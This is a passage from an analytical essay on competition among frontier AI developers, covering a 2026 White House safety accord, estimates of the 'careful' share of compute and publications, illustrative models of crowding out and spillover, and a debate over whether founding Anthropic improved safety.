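The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed there on 29 September 2026, is the most prominent attempt so far to give several developers the same standards. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here means AI and is President Trump's preferred name for it.

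The one-page accord calls for each company to have an internal team that checks whether its controls work, in addition to the internal controls, outside audits and board oversight mentioned earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text mentions possible future laws but contains no penalties.

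Companies with very different attitudes to safety accepted the same list, which supporters of a race to the top could cite as evidence for their view. But it is hard to know how much any careful developer's example contributed, because the companies signed at the president's invitation, two months after the first reports of AI systems breaking into other organisations.

Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because the accord sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead. The accord could make a catastrophe less likely by increasing safety work. If it led every company to spend five times as much on safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall by 21 points, a large improvement for a one-page agreement. But the accord does not require that spending, and Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

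The audits could eventually help researchers determine how rivals respond to one another. If auditors recorded how long each company tested its systems, researchers could see whether companies shortened testing after a competitor raised money or released a stronger model, and whether they lengthened it after a competitor adopted a stricter policy. The accord does not require companies to publish the results.

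## Tracing the effect of a growing careful share

The effect of a grant to a careful developer also depends on c, the share of the industry that is already careful. To estimate this effect, a funder needs a value for c and a view of how p_u, the careless developers' chance of a safe system, changes as c grows. Calculating c requires a measure of effort and a decision about which developers count as careful.

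### Measuring the careful share

Publications are the easiest to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then classed each item as safety or not and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. The paper concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and that someone looking only at recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

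The author also warned that a blog post and a paper can take very different amounts of work. Readers added that the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate website, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. A bigger problem is that companies keep most of their capability research secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. A company that stopped publishing capability research would therefore appear to care more about safety, even if its staff did the same work as before.

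A company's safety share can also fall while its safety effort grows. If it publishes 15 safety posts out of 20 one year and 30 out of 60 the next, the share falls from 75 to 50 percent even though the number of safety posts doubles.

A newer count covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, apart from one conference that had not yet taken place. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers to 8.3 percent. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, though Anthropic's reputation would suggest a higher rank. But only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the researchers could read in full had a clear link to a known safety organisation, AI company or funder. Most published safety research now seems to come from elsewhere, mainly universities. This research can raise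 both p_c and p_u, but it isn't part of either side's share of frontier effort.

Computing power is closer to what c is supposed to measure, because developers need it to build the decisive system. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five developers in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column shows each developer's share of the total of the five central estimates.

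| Developer | Thousands of H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

These figures leave out Chinese developers and include the chips used to answer customers' questions, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that frontier work at Google DeepMind and Meta can't be cleanly separated from other work. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and could presumably give their frontier teams more of it.

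Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If both rates continued, Anthropic's spending would rise by a third relative to OpenAI's every year, so its 19 percent share from December 2025 may already be too low.

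Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's estimated 2025 expenses does not list safety spending separately. It divides the $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for computing used in research and training, $2.7 billion for computing used to serve customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and other costs.

The value of c depends far more on which developers count as careful than on which measure is used. Counting only Anthropic puts c at 0.19, with a range of 0.15 to 0.26 because of uncertainty about Anthropic's own chips. Adding Google DeepMind raises it to 0.45, and adding OpenAI as well raises it to 0.74. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, including all five developers in the table. Anyone who takes such a policy as proof of care would put c at 1, while anyone who thinks no company gives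 up enough speed or profit to count as careful would put it at 0.

### Why safety output is a poor guide to carefulness

The number of safety papers a developer publishes is an unreliable measure of how careful it is. A careful developer may delay a launch for three months or turn down a profitable customer without publishing anything about it, while a careless one can publish many papers on problems its customers complain about. The number of safety staff is also unreliable, because a large company can employ many of them without ever choosing safety over speed.

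Sacrifices are better evidence, provided that a purely commercial company would not have made them. The 2026 training pauses are hard to interpret. They delayed the companies' work, but they followed embarrassing intrusions into other organisations' computers, so a company that cared only about its reputation might also have paused.

Statements to investors are also hard to interpret. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies selling shares have an obvious reason to do this, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not slow down unless the rest of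 the industry does. The refusal to slow down alone matters more, because a careful developer is supposed to give up some speed. But even a developer whose leaders are very worried might refuse if they thought rivals would overtake them.

A developer can also become less careful as it grows. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that will choose a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Counting Anthropic's 19 percent as careful therefore depends heavily on the seven co-founders staying careful.

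### Three ways the careful share can grow

Suppose careful developers account for 20 of 100 units of frontier effort, a share of 0.2. That share can double to 0.4 if careful developers receive new money, if a careless developer becomes careful, or if staff and chips move from careless developers to careful ones.

| What happens | Careful effort | Careless effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money pays for 33 more units | 53 | 80 | 133 |
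| A careless developer with 20 units becomes careful | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Staff and chips worth 20 units move across | 40 | 60 | 100 |

New money increases total spending by a third. The careful developer can publish more, which helps its rivals, but it also bids up researchers' salaries and chip prices. Its greater speed may lead rivals to shorten their testing. The frontier probably moves faster too, leaving less time for slow research.

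When a careless developer becomes careful, the careful share grows without any hiring. The developer's researchers keep their jobs, and managers who used to ignore their warnings may start to listen. Rivals face a slower competitor, so they have less reason to hurry. The main drawback is that customers may leave for a rival that hasn't slowed down, which would shrink the careful share again. According to METR, sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined them later. Those promises may have made some of the companies more careful, though a published policy doesn't prove that a company changed.

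Moving resources from careless developers to careful ones leaves the total unchanged and directly slows the careless developers. It reduces their safety discoveries most if the people who move are their safety researchers, but chips can move without any safety staff. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX has begun to rent some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. If SpaceXAI had given up half of its December 2025 capacity to Anthropic, Anthropic's share of the five developers' total would have risen from 19 to 24 percent. If Anthropic is the more careful of the two, the careful share would have grown without SpaceXAI losing any safety researchers. But SpaceX receives rent, which it can spend on more chips.

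When a careless developer becomes careful, p_u can fall even though no developer has become less safe. Suppose two careless developers have 40 units each, and their systems have a 0.5 and 0.3 chance of being safe, so p_u is 0.4. If the safer developer becomes careful, p_u drops to 0.3 because only the more dangerous one is still in the careless group. With p_c at 0.8, the overall chance of a safe outcome still rises from 0.48 to 0.60. A funder looking for crowding out should therefore follow the same developers over time rather than compare averages for a group whose members have changed.

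Donations can no longer do much to raise an established developer's share. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. At the spending rate that You reports, a $100 million gift would pay for less than one day of Anthropic's computing. Investors could affect its share far more when the company was small. Today, people who want to change the careful share can probably do more by choosing where they work, or by persuading a careless developer's leaders, than by giving to a company this large.

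### The sum at different careful shares

The direct gain and the indirect effect both change as c grows. The table gives P, the overall chance of a safe outcome under winner-only risk, for four illustrative ways p_u might depend on c. In every column, p_c is 0.8 and p_u starts at 0.4.

| Careful share | No response: p_u = 0.4 | Proportional crowding out: 0.4(1 − c) | Steep crowding out: 0.4(1 − c)² | Net spillover: 0.4 + 0.3c |
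|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.404 | 0.372 | 0.467 |
| 0.3 | 0.520 | 0.436 | 0.377 | 0.583 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.675 |
| 0.7 | 0.680 | 0.596 | 0.571 | 0.743 |

With no response, each percentage point of careful share adds 0.4 points to the chance of a safe outcome, wherever c starts.

Under proportional crowding out, a careless developer's chance of a safe system shrinks in step with the careless share of effort. Putting this into the sum gives

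P = 0.8c + 0.4(1 − c)² = 0.4 + 0.4c².

Careful spending raises P very little at first. Increasing c from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.4 percentage points, while increasing it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 5.2. When nearly all effort is careless, a small fall in p_u affects nearly every possible outcome of the race. Once most effort is careful, careless developers seldom win, so losing their discoveries matters less.

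Steep crowding out could happen if a careless developer needed two things that both shrink with its share of effort, such as researchers who can find a method and managers alarmed enough to use it. Halving both would cut its chance of finding and using a method to a quarter. In this column, P falls from 0.40 to about 0.36 near c = 0.18 and returns to 0.40 only near c = 0.38. A similar dip appears with small and large subsidies in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

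A funder who believed in the steep case would have to consider where the spending would stop. Raising the careful share from 0 to 0.3 leaves the world slightly worse off, but raising it to 0.5 leaves it better off. A funder who judged each small grant separately would reject every grant up to c = 0.18 and never reach the point where grants begin to help. It would also be reckless to start spending in the hope that other funders would raise the share far enough to produce a net benefit.

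With a net spillover, careless developers gain more from careful developers' findings and example than they lose from having fewer staff and more rivalry. The first percentage point of careful share then adds 0.7 points to P, of which 0.4 is the direct gain. The benefit shrinks as c grows, partly because fewer careless developers remain to learn from the careful ones, but it always exceeds the direct gain.

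Whether P dips at the start depends on p_0, the value of p_u when c is zero. If p_u = p_0(1 − c)^k, P falls at first only when

k > (p_c − p_0)/p_0.

Here k is the percentage by which p_u falls when the careful share rises from 0 to 1 percent. If p_0 is 0.4, the dip occurs when k exceeds 1. That threshold drops to 0.25 for the optimistic estimate of 0.64 from the earlier list of problems, and rises to about 12 for the pessimistic estimate of 0.06. The dip is therefore a serious concern for someone optimistic about the default path, but almost negligible for a pessimist.

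All these crowding-out formulas also assume that careless developers could lose their whole chance of a safe system. If, as in the earlier example, only 0.1 of their 0.4 chance depends on discoveries they have yet to make, P rises from 0.40 to about 0.42 when c reaches 0.1, even if that part shrinks steeply. The dip disappears, but crowding out still removes almost half of the direct gain.

### Spending models that hold everyone else still

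Some models of safety spending leave out p_u′(c), the response of everyone else, altogether. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how quickly funders should spend their money. They recommended at least 5 percent of capital a year, and up to 35 percent in some cases, when they put actual spending at no more than 3 percent. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it between research and influence over developers. The stock of research R grows at the rate

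x^0.3 − 0.03R.

x is the funder's spending on research, and the last term accounts for old research becoming irrelevant. The exponents and rates are Cook's own estimates. Because the exponent on x is 0.3, doubling spending produces new research only 23 percent faster.

This model assumes that no one else does any research. One reader objected that it suits someone who controls the entire safety budget and whose decisions don't affect what AI developers do. A funder with only part of the budget has to treat the problem as a game in which others respond, which quickly becomes too complicated to solve. The reply was that the work of people worried about AI risk probably didn't change the companies' behaviour much. That was a guess, and much of the case for or against a grant depends on whether it is right.

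Cook and Corlouer expected the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research by outsiders. If outsiders initially produce as much new research as the funder, and they produce 23 percent less when the funder doubles its spending, total new research doesn't increase. They also mention a different model, in which a funder only speeds up research that would have happened anyway. That model is close to the worry about crowding out, but it would still have to allow for spending that slows some research down.

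The model also treats safety research and capabilities as independent, and assumes that the funder's spending cannot change when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer doubted that relaxing these assumptions would change their results much, except perhaps if AGI is a long way off. Their advice on timing may still help a funder who pays for work that others would not do. It is less reliable for grants to a frontier developer, because these affect the race to build AGI as well as the amount of safety research.

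### When either side can cause the catastrophe

Under shared risk, a safe outcome requires both sides to avoid a catastrophe. Let q_c be the chance that careful developers cause none and q_u(c) the chance that careless developers cause none. If the two chances are independent,

P = q_c · q_u(c).

With q_c fixed, P changes at the rate q_c · q_u′(c). A larger careful share now helps only by making the careless developers less dangerous, because being ahead of them does not stop them from causing a catastrophe.

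The next table gives q_u the same four formulas that p_u had, and sets q_c at 0.8.

| Careful share | No response | Proportional crowding out | Steep crowding out | Net spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.320 | 0.288 | 0.259 | 0.344 |
| 0.3 | 0.320 | 0.224 | 0.157 | 0.392 |
| 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.440 |
| 0.7 | 0.320 | 0.096 | 0.029 | 0.488 |

The table starts at 0.1 because the formula applies only while both sides have a frontier developer. With no careful developer, P is 0.4. Adding one creates another possible source of catastrophe, which lowers P to 0.32 unless the careless developers become safer. To bring P back to 0.4, they would have to raise their own chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.4 to 0.5. In the last column, that doesn't happen until c reaches about 0.33.

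The crowding-out columns are probably too pessimistic for large values of c. A careless side with little money left may be too weak to build a dangerous system, so q_u could rise even if its safety research has almost stopped. q_c also need not stay at 0.8. If a grant pays for better safety at the careful developer rather than growth, and raises q_c to 0.9, P rises by an eighth even if no one else responds.

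Under shared risk, adding a careful developer can increase the chance of catastrophe, even though persuading a careless one to become careful can reduce it. Suppose one careful developer has a 95 percent chance of causing no catastrophe and three careless ones have an 80 percent chance each. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Adding a second careful developer lowers it to 46 percent if the others don't change their behavior. Persuading one of the three careless developers to become equally careful raises it to 58 percent.

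### Whether founding Anthropic helped

People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether the founding of Anthropic in 2021 made a safe outcome more likely. The calculation can't settle the disagreement, but it helps to separate the claims.

| Claim | Who makes it | Part of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's systems are likelier to be safe than its rivals' | supporters and some critics | direct gain, p_c − p_u |
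| Its research and example make rivals safer | supporters | p_u′ is positive |
| Another competitor makes everybody hurry | critics | p_u′ is negative, and p_c may fall too |
| It draws in worried people who might otherwise have spoken out | critics | p_u′ is negative |
| Its reputation makes AI look safer and delays regulation | critics | p_u′ is negative, and p_c may fall too |
| Its founders had already sped up AI at OpenAI | critics | evidence about p_c only |

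Some critics think the direct gain is real but small. One guessed that most AI companies care about a tenth as much about safety as they should, and Anthropic about 15 percent as much. The same critic estimated that each dollar Anthropic spends does 75 percent as much harm as a dollar spent by an average AI company. The critic thought that a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone, but that the company did more harm than good overall by increasing competition. The critic also saw a substantial but less than even chance that Anthropic had done more harm than any other company, because its reputation might persuade people that regulation was unnecessary.

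A supporter who once opposed Anthropic's founding later came to think it was a good decision. This person trusted Anthropic's leaders more than OpenAI's, and doubted that OpenAI taking over Anthropic would make extinction less likely, since the other competitors would keep racing. But they thought Alphabet taking over both companies would make it less likely, because there would be fewer competitors and Alphabet has better security and less commercial need to hurry. They therefore accepted the critics' point about competition, and disagreed mainly about how much it matters compared with who leads each company.

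The critics' best argument about competition is that a race with fewer competitors takes fewer departures to end. If Anthropic had never existed, either OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have had no close rival if the other had dropped out. Each competitor also has a better chance of winning a race of two than a race of three, so it gains more from making its own system safe. Gan's model also supports this argument. However, the supporter replied that closing one large company may be no easier than closing two companies half its size. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers might also have filled the gap. The critics' argument is strong only if most of Anthropic's staff and investment would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, and nobody has shown that they would.

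Critics also point to what Anthropic's founders did before 2021. Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He argued for making language models larger as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that OpenAI would have a lead it could use to work on safety. Most of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and size. The paper presumably encouraged other companies to build larger models. The journalist Karen Hao has argued that no other company would have spent so heavily on this approach before ChatGPT showed that it could be profitable.

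This history may be a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's founders will choose safety over speed, and so to lower p_c. But it can't count as a harm of founding Anthropic, because it happened before the company existed. ChatGPT, which did the most to set off the race, was also OpenAI's product. Founding Anthropic should instead be compared with what the founders would otherwise have done from 2021 onwards. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or faster. If they had gone to universities or campaigned for regulation, there might have been one fewer competitor.

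The critics also argue that the safety work of those years mostly fixed superficial problems that customers and governments would have forced any company to fix. They cite Microsoft, which had to restrain its chatbot Sydney after the public reaction in 2023. If they are right, Anthropic's research on such problems has added little to p_u. Their argument would not apply to its research on hidden problems, which no customer would have asked for.

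As a rough estimate, if Anthropic is the only careful developer and has its December 2025 share of computing power, 19 percent, P is 8 percentage points higher than with a careful share of zero when rivals don't respond, 1 point higher under proportional crowding out, 4 points lower under steep crowding out, and 12 points higher with a net spillover. These four results differ only because of the assumed response of the other developers. Under shared risk, Anthropic's existence has to make the others safer by enough to offset the danger Anthropic itself adds. If its own chance of causing no catastrophe is 80 percent, theirs has to rise by a quarter, and if it is 95 percent, theirs has to rise by about 5 percent.

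Whether to support Anthropic now is a separate question from whether founding it was good. Under winner-only risk, raising its share from 0.19 to 0.3 increases P in all four columns, including the one in which founding it did harm, because 0.19 is just past the bottom of the dip. Someone who regrets the founding could therefore consistently want the company to grow. Closing it would not restore the world of 2020, because its staff would take their knowledge to other developers and its rivals already know how much money there is to be made.
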